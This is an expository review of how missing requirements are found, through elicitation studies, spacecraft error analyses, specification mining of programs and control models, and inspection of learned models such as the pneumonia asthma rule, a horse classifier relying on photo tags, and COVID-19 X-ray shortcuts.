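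Software teams sometimes miss a whole category of requirements. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (Palomares, Franch and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2011 survey by Elahi and colleagues of 374 people at 237 companies in China. It found that teams often did not ask about or document security requirements early on, and mostly considered them while writing the software. In another Chinese survey, of 377 people, Liu and colleagues asked what happens when requirements change after the customer has signed the contract. They found that 14 per cent kept to the contract and 80 per cent tried to negotiate.

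Palomares and colleagues interviewed 24 practitioners at 12 Swedish IT companies. They struggled to understand stakeholders' needs and decide which mattered most, and unstable requirements were a major problem. Except in small projects, the practitioners relied mainly on meetings and workshops to gather requirements. Developers and architects took part more often than business staff. Customers often took part, but less so at companies that build products for a general market, where there may be no particular customer to object to a design.

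### Errors in two spacecraft

Error records depend less on opinion. In *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, studied software errors that engineers had found while integrating and testing the systems of two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Of these, 87 in Voyager and 122 in Galileo could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz looked for the fault in the program, the human mistake behind it, and then the weakness in the development process that made the mistake likely.

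About half of these safety-related faults (52 per cent in Voyager and 47 per cent in Galileo) were in functions that were present but behaved wrongly. In other cases a necessary operation was missing, often a check that incoming data were reasonable. Apart from interface faults between components, the main human cause was failing to recognise or understand a requirement. According to a 2017 summary of Lutz's paper, missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind. Errors that did not affect safety more often came from the design stage.

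Most engineers would probably have agreed, if asked, that the software should check its incoming data. Lutz recommended writing such defences into the requirements, including what the software should do under unexpected conditions. The interface faults instead arose because hardware and software teams communicated poorly and nobody had properly documented how the hardware behaved, so programmers worked from false beliefs about it. In Zave and Jackson's formula, these false beliefs are errors in D.

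Engineers also discovered requirements after testing had ended. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski examined changes that engineers made to the requirements of seven spacecraft after problems in flight. Lutz and Mikulski also argue, in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, that engineers continue to discover requirements during and after deployment in many complicated systems.

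An error log records only the missing requirements that somebody found. If testing finds 40, the log doesn't show whether the project missed 45 or 400. People who classify errors afterwards also know the outcome, which can make an omission look more obvious than it was. Some violations of unstated requirements cause no visible failure. Lending software that treats one group of applicants unfairly might run for years without anyone reporting an error.

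### What analysts hear but do not write down

To measure what goes missing, researchers need a complete list to compare with. In *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process*, Aranda, Dieste and Juristo (2024) drew up a list for each of two simplified problems, a battery-recycling process that was unfamiliar to participants and instant messaging, which they knew well. Each list had just over 50 elements, made up of requirements, processes, and concepts such as "battery" or "message". Across the experiments, 134 people, most of them master's students, played the analyst. In the main series, they spent 30 minutes interviewing someone playing the client and then usually had 90 minutes to write down everything they had learned.

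On average, the analysts' reports contained 42 per cent of the recycling elements and 35 per cent of the messaging elements. The analysts tended to find the same elements. They reported the central ones, such as the machine that separates the batteries, and those closely connected to them, but missed the outlying ones. Experienced analysts showed much the same pattern as beginners, although few participants had worked with requirements for more than five years.

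Aranda and colleagues then replaced the interview with a recording that described the whole problem. Fourteen people heard a recording about recycling, and ten heard one about messaging. They could stop and replay it within a 20-minute limit. Each person wrote a report and then answered a questionnaire about the elements.

| Average share of elements identified | Battery recycling | Messaging |
|---|---|---|
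| Interview, then written report | 42% | 35% |
| Recording, then written report | 56% | 35% |
| Recording, then questionnaire | 67% | 71% |

For messaging, the reports contained only half as much as the same people recalled when answering the questionnaire. The recording had covered everything, so neither tacit knowledge nor poor interviewing can explain the difference. The groups were small, and the questions probably jogged some memories. Still, analysts seem to leave out a good part of what they hear when they write it up. A checklist might recover much of that with far less work than training and inspecting a model.

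Better questions also help. Aranda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pitts and Browne asked 54 practising analysts to gather requirements for an online grocery shop. Specific prompts produced more requirements, and a more complete set, than general questions did. In a separate experiment on business decisions, Agarwal and Tanniru found that beginners using a structured interview did better than experienced analysts using an unstructured one.

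### What ship surveyors could not explain in an interview

Checklists and prompts are less useful when the person answering cannot explain what they know or does not think it worth mentioning. Gervasi and colleagues use the term "unknown known" for something that a customer knows but withholds from the analyst. *Knowns and Unknowns* (Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, 2023) adds that people probably withhold it unintentionally. The term covers both tacit knowledge and needs that a customer could easily state but sees no reason to bring up.

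Sutcliffe and Sawyer wrote about the harder case in which neither side realises that anything is missing. One suggestion is to watch people at work, but Sutcliffe and Sawyer noted that observations may be open to several interpretations and that finding a new requirement this way depends on luck. Sporsem and colleagues also cite them for the view that no technique has a clear advantage over structured interviews.

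Sporsem and colleagues tried observation at DNV, a company whose surveyors inspect ships and issue the certificates required to sail in international waters. DNV was replacing the software that about 1,000 surveyors use to plan inspections and record problems. Its developers had begun with a three-day workshop, where 50 surveyors discussed the existing software and what it lacked. Every two or three months, the developers also ran user tests by video call, in which a surveyor shared their screen while attempting a task in the new software. The developers found this contact very valuable and corrected some of their assumptions because of it, but they knew they were still missing something. One had never been on a tanker and had "no idea what things really look like".

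The researchers spent more than 80 hours with seven surveyors, following them through storage tanks and up crane towers. Within minutes of boarding a ship, one surveyor decided to check all the lights certified for explosive environments, and then found numerous other problems. When the researchers asked why, the surveyor mentioned experience and small clues, and said, "I get this gut feeling." Surveyors notice things like fresh paint, an untidy deck or signs of stress in the crew. This is tacit knowledge in the strict sense, because the surveyor could not describe it to the developers and thought that people could learn it only through years of experience.

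Other needs were easy to state once someone had seen the work. DNV had added a chat function to save surveyors' discussions of difficult problems for colleagues to use later. Surveyors used it for simple questions but telephoned each other about hard ones because, one said, calls led to fewer misunderstandings. The software also required many taps to record a problem. Surveyors wanted to record problems during short, unpredictable breaks, such as while the crew measured the gas in a tank, so they took photographs or made handwritten notes instead. In interviews, they had left out such details and described a simpler job than the one the researchers saw.

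Surveyors also missed the red marking that the old checklists had used for new items. Without it, they had to search for those items in the new system's menus. They easily recognised the requirement once the software violated it.

Inspecting the software would have revealed few of these needs. A reviewer could have counted the taps, but would have seen a problem only if they knew about the short breaks. The chat function's code contained nothing about people's preference for the telephone. A record of how surveyors used the function would have helped more, because it would have shown that the difficult discussions were missing.

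This evidence comes from one company, and the researchers did not compare observation with the same number of hours of extra interviews. Surveyors and managers broadly confirmed the researchers' account, but nobody measured whether observation led to better software. Sporsem and colleagues argue that luck matters less when the aim is to understand the job and its constraints than when it is to identify particular requirements.

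### Showing people something to react to

Visits to ships are expensive, so teams often show stakeholders a prototype or unfinished software instead. Palomares and colleagues report that prototypes were among the most common techniques in the Naming the Pain surveys, along with interviews and organised meetings. The popularity of prototypes is not evidence that they uncover hidden requirements. In DNV's user tests, surveyors similarly reacted to software still in development. The tests corrected some false assumptions, but they took place over video calls, so no surveyor had to stop and wait for the crew to test a tank for gas.

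People's comments also depend on what they are shown. Aranda and colleagues describe a study by Engelbrektsson, who ran four focus groups on the design of a new tram. Some groups saw a real tram, and others saw slides of trams in use. The slides prompted more comments about the entrance and doors than the real tram did. Engelbrektsson suspected that some provocative pictures had drawn attention to the steep steps, but the study did not test this. A plot or heat map of a model might steer people's attention in the same way. Their objections would then partly reflect which features the picture made prominent, and they might overlook a worse problem.

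### Requirements in machine-learning projects

Customers who commission a learned model have to agree on how to measure its success, but they may not understand the measures. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed four data scientists, two in research and two in industry. One said that customers do not understand performance measures. Another gave the example of a model meant to detect errors in a dataset where 10 per cent of the entries are wrong. A model that always outputs "no error" is right 90 per cent of the time but finds no errors. It would meet a customer's written requirement of 90 per cent accuracy, but not the unstated requirement that it find errors.

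Settling what customers will accept is also hard before a model is trained. Vogelsang and Borg cite a survey by Ishikawa and Yoshioka in which respondents named requirements engineering the most difficult part of developing machine-learning systems. The respondents' main concern was making decisions with customers, because nobody can estimate or guarantee in advance how accurate a model will be.

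The data scientists came close to recommending inspection as a way to find requirements when they discussed discrimination. One noted that tools can balance a model's treatment of different groups, but only if someone first specifies which attributes matter. Another suggested ranking the model's inputs by importance, which would show, for instance, whether religion determines who gets a job. Vogelsang and Borg propose that a requirements engineer then assess whether the important inputs indicate unacceptable discrimination. This requires knowing how the system will be used, because gender or race may be legitimately relevant in a medical system.

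One of the industry data scientists described how a trained model can expose a legal problem. As this person understood European data protection law, a company must know what data a model will need before developing it. The data scientist might expect to need 20 of 100 inputs, but cannot tell which 20 until after training, and so has to ask for consent to use all 100. The legal department then objects that the company is collecting 80 inputs it does not use. The law existed before the model, but the conflict becomes clear only when someone sees which inputs the model needs.

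Interviews with four people show what some practitioners thought possible in 2019, but not how often a list of a model's important inputs has led anyone to a requirement they had not already considered.

*From Failure to Alignment*, a more recent paper, also looks for requirements after training, but its framework uses failures to prompt developers to explore alternative requirements for the data, the model and the whole system. The paper demonstrates the framework on an example from autonomous driving. NASA's engineers also learned of missing requirements from errors, though without a framework designed for the purpose. Inspection would have an advantage over both approaches if it could reveal such requirements before anything went wrong.

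## Extracting requirements from programs and control systems

Engineers often inherit software that works but has no usable specification, and researchers have been building tools to propose one for more than twenty years. Such a tool typically records the running system and lists rules the system appears to follow. An engineer reading the list may recognise a rule that everyone relied on but nobody wrote down, or object to one that the system shouldn't follow. Because most of these tools work from recorded behaviour, they are closer to behavioural testing than to model inspection. But they produce general statements that a person can accept or reject, which a test suite does not.

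### Rules from recorded runs

*Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) introduced *specification mining* as a way to learn how programs should use a shared library. Its tool records a program's calls to the library and looks for common sequences. A server, for example, opens a socket (an endpoint for network traffic), attaches it to an address, accepts connections and then closes it. The tool summarises many such records as a state machine showing which calls may follow others, and drops rare steps. The method relies on common behaviour usually being correct. If a program fails to close the socket in a rare case, the mined rule will still include closing it, and a checking tool can use the rule to find the mistake.

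They tested the method on programs for X11, a windowing system, using a rule from its manual about copying and pasting. A program that claims ownership of the selected text must supply the time of the event, such as a mouse click, that led to the claim. The tool could not learn this rule from all the programs together because several of them broke it. An expert therefore approved a rule mined from one program, checked the others against it one at a time, and widened it whenever it rejected correct behaviour.

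Of the 15 programs checked, 4 passed and 11 failed. Six failed because the mined rule was still too narrow, and two had real bugs. The other three broke the rule harmlessly, because they used the selection mechanism for their own communication instead of for copying and pasting. The method unexpectedly exposed a gap in the written specification, and Ammons and colleagues concluded that the manual needed clarifying. However, only an expert could tell the harmless violations from the bugs.

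*Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes Daikon, a tool that looks for *invariants*, conditions that always hold at a particular point in a program. Daikon starts with a long list of possible invariants, for example that a variable never changes, stays within some range or is always smaller than another variable. It then runs the program on test cases, records the variables' values at the start and end of each procedure, and discards a possible invariant as soon as a recorded value contradicts it. It reports the remaining conditions that have enough data to support them.

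In one example, Ernst and colleagues used Daikon on a textbook program that adds up the N numbers in an array B. They ran the program on 100 random arrays, each containing between 7 and 13 numbers. Daikon correctly reported that the result equals the sum of B, as the textbook's formal specification required. It also reported that N equals the length of B, which the program needs to work as intended but the textbook had omitted. However, it reported that N is between 7 and 13 as well, which was true only because of the arrays they had chosen. That statement disappeared when they used more varied arrays.

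In a second experiment, two programmers were adding a feature to an undocumented 563-line program that searches for text and replaces it. They expected one position in an array to come before another whenever a certain procedure began, but Daikon reported only that the first position was never after the second. When the programmers looked up the runs in which the two were equal, they found positions of 101 or more in an array with 100 places, a bug that a suite of 5,542 tests had not revealed.

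Ernst and colleagues accept that the programmers could have learned everything they did through careful reading and ordinary debugging tools, but argue that a list of invariants draws attention to facts nobody would have thought to check. People hope for the same benefit from inspecting learned models. Here, though, the surprise was about how the program worked rather than what it should do, since any programmer would already have agreed that it should not overrun an array.

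### How many mined rules prove useful

Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009), in *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts*, ran Daikon on 25 classes (units of code) whose programmers had already written some conditions. Daikon produced more than 19,500 conditions, of which about a third were wrong or irrelevant. The relevant ones still outnumbered the programmers' conditions by about five to one. But Daikon found only about 60 per cent of the programmers' conditions, so recovering requirements from behaviour can miss some that people considered important enough to write down.

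The results can be better when the purpose is narrow. Nimmer and Ernst (2002) used Daikon's kind of analysis to supply the conditions an automatic checker needs to prove that a program will run without certain errors. Small test suites were enough to capture nearly all of these conditions. The checker can determine whether each condition holds, so this use doesn't require anyone to decide what stakeholders want.

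Mined rules did much worse at finding bugs in real projects. In *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues (2019) monitored the tests of 200 open-source projects for violations of 17 mined rules and 182 handwritten ones. They examined a random sample of 200 violations of the mined rules and judged about 98 per cent to be false alarms. Only 3 of the 17 rules led to a bug. Handwritten rules also produced mostly false alarms, which made up 83 per cent of the 652 violations examined. The researchers reported 95 bugs in total, and developers fixed or accepted 76 of them, but the researchers estimate that the inspection and reporting took 1,200 hours.

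### Fitting numbers to a requirement

Control systems need a different approach because their requirements are about quantities that change over time. A car's controller, for example, might adjust the fuel supply many times a second. Engineers usually simulate the controller and engine together before building either. Jin, Donzé and colleagues at Toyota and the University of California, Berkeley, worked with such simulations in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models* (2015). They report that requirements in the car industry can be as vague as "signal should eventually settle". Their method finds numbers that make such a statement precise.

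An engineer first supplies a template with unknown numbers. Let y(t) be the quantity being controlled at time t, y\* its target and T the end of the simulation. A limit on overshoot, which is how far the quantity goes past its target, has the form

y(t) − y\* ≤ c for all t from 0 to T

and a settling-time requirement has the form

|y(t) − y\*| ≤ δ for all t from τ to T

The first says that y never exceeds its target by more than c. The second says that from time τ onwards, y stays within a band of width δ on either side of the target. The tool then repeats three steps:

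1. It finds the tightest values of the unknown numbers that make the template true of every recorded run.
2. It searches for a new run that violates the resulting statement.
3. If it finds one, it adds that run to the records and returns to step 1. Otherwise it stops and reports the statement.

The values must be tight, because loose ones produce statements that are true but useless, such as that a car never exceeds 500 miles per hour. A value is tight if a slightly stricter one would make the statement false for some recorded run. For many templates, the tool can find such a value quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, because if a car never exceeds 100 miles per hour, it never exceeds any higher speed either.

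For each run, the tool calculates a margin that measures how close the run comes to breaking the statement. For overshoot, the margin is c minus the largest value of y(t) − y\* in the run, so a negative margin means a violation. The tool looks for violations by changing the simulation's inputs, such as how far the driver presses the accelerator, to make the margin as small as possible.

Suppose a driver sets a car's cruise control to 20 km/h above its current speed, and the engineer fixes δ at 2 km/h. The table shows the car's speed relative to the target in three simulated runs, with readings every five seconds.

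| Run | 0 s | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s | 20 s | 25 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat road | −20 | +3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Downhill | −20 | +6 | −3 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Downhill with a heavy load | −20 | +8 | −5 | +3 | −1 | 0 |

The tool starts with the flat road and proposes c = 3 and τ = 10. It then varies the slope and finds the downhill run, which has an overshoot margin of 3 − 6 = −3 and is still 3 km/h below the target at 10 seconds, so it raises the values to c = 6 and τ = 15. The heavily loaded car violates these too, so the tool raises them to c = 8 and τ = 20. If it finds no violation in another thousand simulations, it reports that the car never goes more than 8 km/h over the target and stays within 2 km/h of it from 20 seconds onwards.

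An engineer who reads this may realise that 8 km/h is enough to get the driver a speeding fine, and decide that the limit, which nobody had written down before, should be 3 km/h. The tool supplied the 8 km/h figure, but someone who knows what drivers want has to choose the limit.

If δ is also unknown, several answers are equally tight. In the same three runs, the car settles to within 5 km/h after 10 seconds and to within 2 km/h after 20, so the engineer has to choose which number to minimise first. In Jin and colleagues' model of a petrol engine's fuel controller, minimising the settling time first shortened it by about 11 per cent but widened the band by 50 per cent.

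The search can also miss violations. Jin and colleagues used a model of an automatic gearbox to find the shortest time it stays in second gear after changing into it. The search returned 1.05 seconds from 5 random starting points, 0.14 seconds from 100, and 0.06 seconds from 1,000. This search was especially hard because gears are whole numbers, so small changes to the inputs often left the margin unchanged and gave the tool no indication of where to look. For systems like these, no general method is guaranteed to find a violation whenever one exists.

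### A fault in a diesel engine controller

The largest test was of an experimental controller for a diesel engine's air supply, whose model had more than 4,000 components. The designers wanted to know how the pressure in the intake manifold, which carries air to the cylinders, would respond to a sudden change in fuel injection. The search disproved seven proposed limits on the pressure's overshoot but could not disprove the eighth. This took 7,000 simulations over 13 hours.

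Jin and colleagues then looked for a settling time. The designers said a short settling time mattered more than a small error, as long as the error stayed within 10 per cent of the signal's amplitude. After four rounds, the proposed settling time was almost at the end of the simulation, and the error was still too large. The search had found a run in which the pressure kept oscillating. The designers had not expected this and confirmed that it was a real bug. Jin and colleagues traced it to a wrong value in a lookup table, a list of precomputed numbers that the controller uses so it doesn't have to calculate them while the engine runs.

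The designers corrected the fault and simplified the model to about 3,000 components. Jin and colleagues reran the search on the new version, with more than 100,000 simulations for the settling time, and the oscillation did not reappear.

The engineers already wanted the pressure to settle but had not put that requirement into numbers, so the method revealed their controller's failure to meet it rather than a new requirement. To find the oscillation with an ordinary search for violations, they would have had to describe its size, frequency and starting time precisely before anyone knew that it existed. The settling template did not need that description. The engineers found the problem in simulated behaviour and needed to look inside the model only to find its cause.

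### Reading thresholds from a fitted model

In the workshop slides *Interpretable Machine Learning for Requirements Development*, Gillespie (2024) proposes inspecting a learned model to set requirements for equipment that does not exist yet. Most of the examples are military. One is an American programme to develop radios, which cost $6 billion before it was cancelled and produced a 207-pound radio that was meant to be mobile. Gillespie argues that users' wishes are often not enough to define achievable requirements that engineers can defend.

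Engineers first simulate a mission many times, varying attributes such as speed and sensor range and recording a measure of success. They then train a model, such as a random forest, to predict success from the attributes. A *partial dependence plot* shows how the average prediction changes as one attribute changes. In Gillespie's illustration, predicted success rises steeply until an attribute reaches about 5 and then levels off, so 5 is a sensible minimum to require. Another attribute has a slight but steady effect, so its minimum can be fairly low. A third attribute's plot is flat, so it may need no requirement.

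This is closer to model inspection than the other methods here, but the plots are invented examples, and Gillespie reports no project that used them to set a successful requirement. Averages can also mislead. If greater speed raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points in half of the missions and lowers it by 20 in the other half, the plot will be flat even though speed affects every mission. An additive model's curves are exact, so they do not have this problem.

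The fitted model also describes only the simulation, so if the simulation leaves out maintenance, no plot will show that a faster vehicle breaks down more often. A curve that levels off at 5 shows where further improvement brings little benefit, but someone still has to decide whether that level of success is good enough and worth the cost.

### Inferring intentions from code with language models

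Language models can use the names and comments in source code, which often describe what the programmers meant the code to do. Recordings of variables and function calls do not contain this evidence. If a function is named "refund within 30 days" but allows 60, a record of its behaviour contains only the 60, while someone who reads the code can see the conflict. Large neural networks have no such labels on their internal parts, so methods that succeed with source code may not work on them.

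*The Code of Theseus* (2026) notes that comparatively few studies infer intended functions directly from source code, and that existing methods do not reconstruct the requirements of an entire code repository. One method it reviews generates user stories (short descriptions of what a user wants to do) from programs of fewer than 350 lines.

Other tools write formal specifications that software can check. *Specification-Based Code-Text-Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution* (2026) reports that one such tool, SpecGen, produced verifiable specifications for 279 of 385 programs. That is a good result for documenting code, but a successful check shows only that the specification and the program agree. If the program contains a mistake, an accurate specification may present it as intended behavior.

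Several recent tools therefore look for evidence of intention outside the code. SpecRover, described in *Agentic AI for Software* (2025), starts with a problem report, which already contains a person's complaint about the current behaviour, and infers what each relevant function should do. *AfterVibe* (2026) extracts specifications from a developer's conversation with a coding agent and from the resulting code changes. For old systems with no such record, *Reversa* (2026) proposes specifications that give a confidence level for each part and mark the gaps, so an engineer would at least know what to ask about.

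Language models can also make wrong assumptions about how people use a program. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) examines mistaken bug reports about cURL, a program for transferring data. In one case, the verdict on some cookie-storage code depended on whether several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) could use it at once. In cURL they could not, but the language model had allowed for it. In terms of Zave and Jackson's formula, the model had read S correctly but assumed the wrong D.

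### What a system does and what it should do

A mined statement describes what a system does, which may not be what its stakeholders want. *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* therefore treats statements extracted from simulations as "de facto" specifications, which an engineer must refine into requirements. Adopting them unchanged would write existing faults into the requirements. For example, any settling requirement that the faulty diesel controller satisfied would have had to permit its oscillation, and later versions could have oscillated in the same way without failing a test.

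More data cannot remove this limit. A thousand more runs would show more accurately how far the cruise control overshoots, but not how much overshoot drivers would accept. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) makes a similar point formally by representing a user's intention as the set of all programs the user would accept. No tool can test directly whether a program belongs to that set, because only the user knows what is in it. Mining helps most with the third of the five premises in the argument for inspection, since it produces findings a stakeholder can judge, such as "8 km/h over the target", but the stakeholder still has to decide whether they are acceptable.

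People find even an easier version of this task difficult. In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012) gave 30 students at two Korean universities a small Java program and a list of invariants from Daikon, and asked which were correct. The researchers told the students to assume that the program's current behaviour was right, so they did not have to decide what it should do. Depending on the program and the university, the students on average misjudged between 9 and 32 per cent of the correct invariants and between 26 and 59 per cent of the incorrect ones. They worked on paper with unfamiliar code and limited time, so a program's developers might do better, but the developers would also have to decide whether each correct invariant described something they wanted.

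Automatic suggestions may do little to broaden people's ideas about requirements. *Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications* reports user studies in which developers chose which automatically inferred conditions their software should enforce. They used the suggestions to express more precisely the kinds of condition they already enforced, but did not try other kinds for which the technique was better suited.

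## Medical and image models whose flaws were found by reading them

In the best-known case, someone read a learned model and found behavior that its users would have forbidden. The model came from a mid-1990s hospital project in which several institutions wanted to know whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. If it could, hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which costs less and spares them the dangers of a hospital stay.

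### The asthma rule

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, the best network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would give 0.5.

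The project also tried a less accurate system that learned rules people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that nobody needed medical training to question this, and the team asked the project's doctors about it at their next meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, so they would have admitted these patients at once, perhaps straight to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and seek help sooner. Prompt, aggressive treatment had apparently made them less likely to die than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent them home without that treatment.

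The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. It could have corrected this, for example by retraining them without the asthma patients, but it could not tell what else they had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive especially aggressive treatment and so look safe to send home. The team rejected the networks and used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

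The team read one model and drew a conclusion about another trained on the same data, without anyone looking inside a neural network. This was reasonable because the pattern was in the data, so any accurate model would probably learn it. The same inference would not work for flaws that depend on the random seed, like some of those D'Amour and colleagues found.

### What the first inspection missed

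Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 46 inputs for each of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. The model consisted of 46 single-input plots and ten plots for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, so the researchers got a readable model without giving up accuracy.

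The plots showed the asthma pattern again, along with a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The rule-based system had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the project had never discussed them. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care, but wanted further investigation before anyone edited the model.

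In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of these effects from the same records. A history of chest pain lowered the odds of death by more than 30 per cent, asthma by 20 per cent and chronic lung disease by 18 per cent. In an additive model of this kind, effects on the odds multiply. For a patient with a 10 per cent risk of death (odds of 1 to 9), having all three conditions would multiply the odds by 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.46 and lower the risk to about 5 per cent, whereas a doctor would expect the risk to rise.

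One plot revealed a problem with the records. It showed that the model treated all heart rates between 40 and 120 alike. The researchers investigated and found that the dataset had no heart rates in that range, apparently because hospital staff had considered them normal and entered them as 0.

### Writing out the missing requirement

The builders had specified a set of hospital records and the goal of predicting who died. A model trained this way estimates

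P(death | patient's condition, the care such patients usually receive)

but to decide whom to send home, a hospital needs

P(death | patient's condition, treatment at home)

The missing requirement was therefore to predict risk without the special care that some patients had received. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) instead describes it as the risk of death if every patient received the same quality of care, but this doesn't specify which care. A patient might do well on an ordinary ward but badly at home, so the two versions could lead to different decisions.

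The records could not satisfy either version because, according to Lengerich and colleagues, they covered only inpatients and so included no one whom doctors had treated at home. Flattening the asthma curve would make the model treat asthma as irrelevant, although the doctors considered it dangerous. Someone could redraw the curve so that asthma raised the risk, but they would have to decide by how much. Caruana advises keeping the asthma column, training the model and then editing the curve, though whether clinicians make good edits is a separate question. If the column were deleted, correlated inputs such as wheezing could absorb part of asthma's effect, and nobody could then see that part labelled as asthma.

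Testing the model at other hospitals would probably not have exposed the problem. The records already came from 78 hospitals in 23 American states. Doctors elsewhere presumably also treat asthma patients with pneumonia urgently, so reproducing the pattern would have improved the model's score.

A different behavioural test would have exposed the flaw, even in a neural network. A tester could have changed asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record and watched the predicted risk fall. With only 46 inputs, they could have tested each one this way without suspecting any in particular. The additive model makes this check easier and more complete. The doctors could explain the pattern once they saw it, so the requirement was unwritten but not tacit. A good interviewer who asked which patients they treated most urgently might have learned of it before anyone trained a model.

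### The same model in an insurer's hands

Caruana points out that the asthma pattern would be useful to an insurance company. An insurer setting prices and reserving money for future care wants to know how many patients will die given the treatment they actually receive, so correcting the asthma curve would make its forecasts worse. In his slides *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the original model correct for actuarial use but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

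An inspector could not have known from the model and its training data alone whether the asthma curve was a fault. They would also have needed to know how the hospital planned to use the predictions. The same is true of Berry's stop-sign detector, which might be good enough for collecting pictures but unacceptable in a car. In the pneumonia project, the people who read the rule knew about the plan to send low-risk patients home.

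### A horse classifier that read the caption

Hospital records have named columns, which makes a model of them fairly easy to discuss with a doctor. Photographs are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used an input attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the model's output score and works backwards through the model, dividing the score among the pixels so that

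R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d = f(x)

where f(x) is the score for image x and R_p is the share that pixel p receives. The shares form a heat map.

The researchers compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well on its test photographs. The network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, but the older model's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a small text tag crediting their source. Nobody had noticed the tags' connection with horses, since people rarely look through thousands of training images.

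Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested this by editing photographs. Removing the tag from a horse photograph greatly weakened the older model's prediction but barely affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older model's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits were behavioural tests, but nobody would have had much reason to try them without the heat map.

The builders had specified labelled photographs and a measure of accuracy, but they had not written down that the model should recognise horses by the animals themselves. Anyone would have agreed to that requirement in advance, but inspection revealed that the photographs allowed a model to violate it. This suggests a more specific requirement that source tags must not affect the label. The standard test set could not reveal the problem because its photographs had the same tags. Testing on horse photographs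 from elsewhere would probably have shown lower accuracy, but not that the tag was the cause.

Researchers call this kind of reliance a "Clever Hans" effect. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes Hans as a horse that appeared to understand human language but was responding to the questioner's facial expressions, and could not answer when the face was hidden.

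To avoid reading every heat map by hand, Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a method that groups similar ones automatically. For horses, it found groups in which the older model relied on a horse and rider, on the tag in upright photographs, on the tag in wide photographs, and on hurdles or other riding equipment. Hurdles might be an acceptable cue for sorting pictures of riding competitions, but they would be a spurious one for finding loose horses on a motorway.

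The grouping method also exposed a flaw in the neural network, which recognised some aeroplanes partly by the borders of the image. The network needs square images, so the developers had padded the photographs, and around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had already looked through heat maps for all 20 categories by hand without noticing this. Testing on photographs from another collection might not have revealed it either, because the developers would have padded them the same way.

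### X-ray models in the COVID-19 pandemic

In 2020, several teams reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noted that many of these teams had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. In their reconstruction of such a dataset, 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. A network could therefore tell positive images from negative ones by any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the image.

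The first sign of trouble came from a test on outside data. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024), which gives the fuller account, reports an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the training sources but 0.76 on images from Spanish hospitals. Guessing gives 0.5, so the networks had lost about half of their advantage over guessing. Nine other model designs also did worse on the outside images. X-rays in publications may show more obvious disease, which could have explained the drop. But the drop remained when the researchers counted outside images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

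Inspection helped to explain it. Heat maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but often also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but often changed the side markers and the brightness of the borders too.

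The researchers confirmed that the markers mattered by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost 50 per cent (log odds of −13.86 to −0.01). Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. They confirmed in a random sample of other X-rays that the models relied on the markers more generally.

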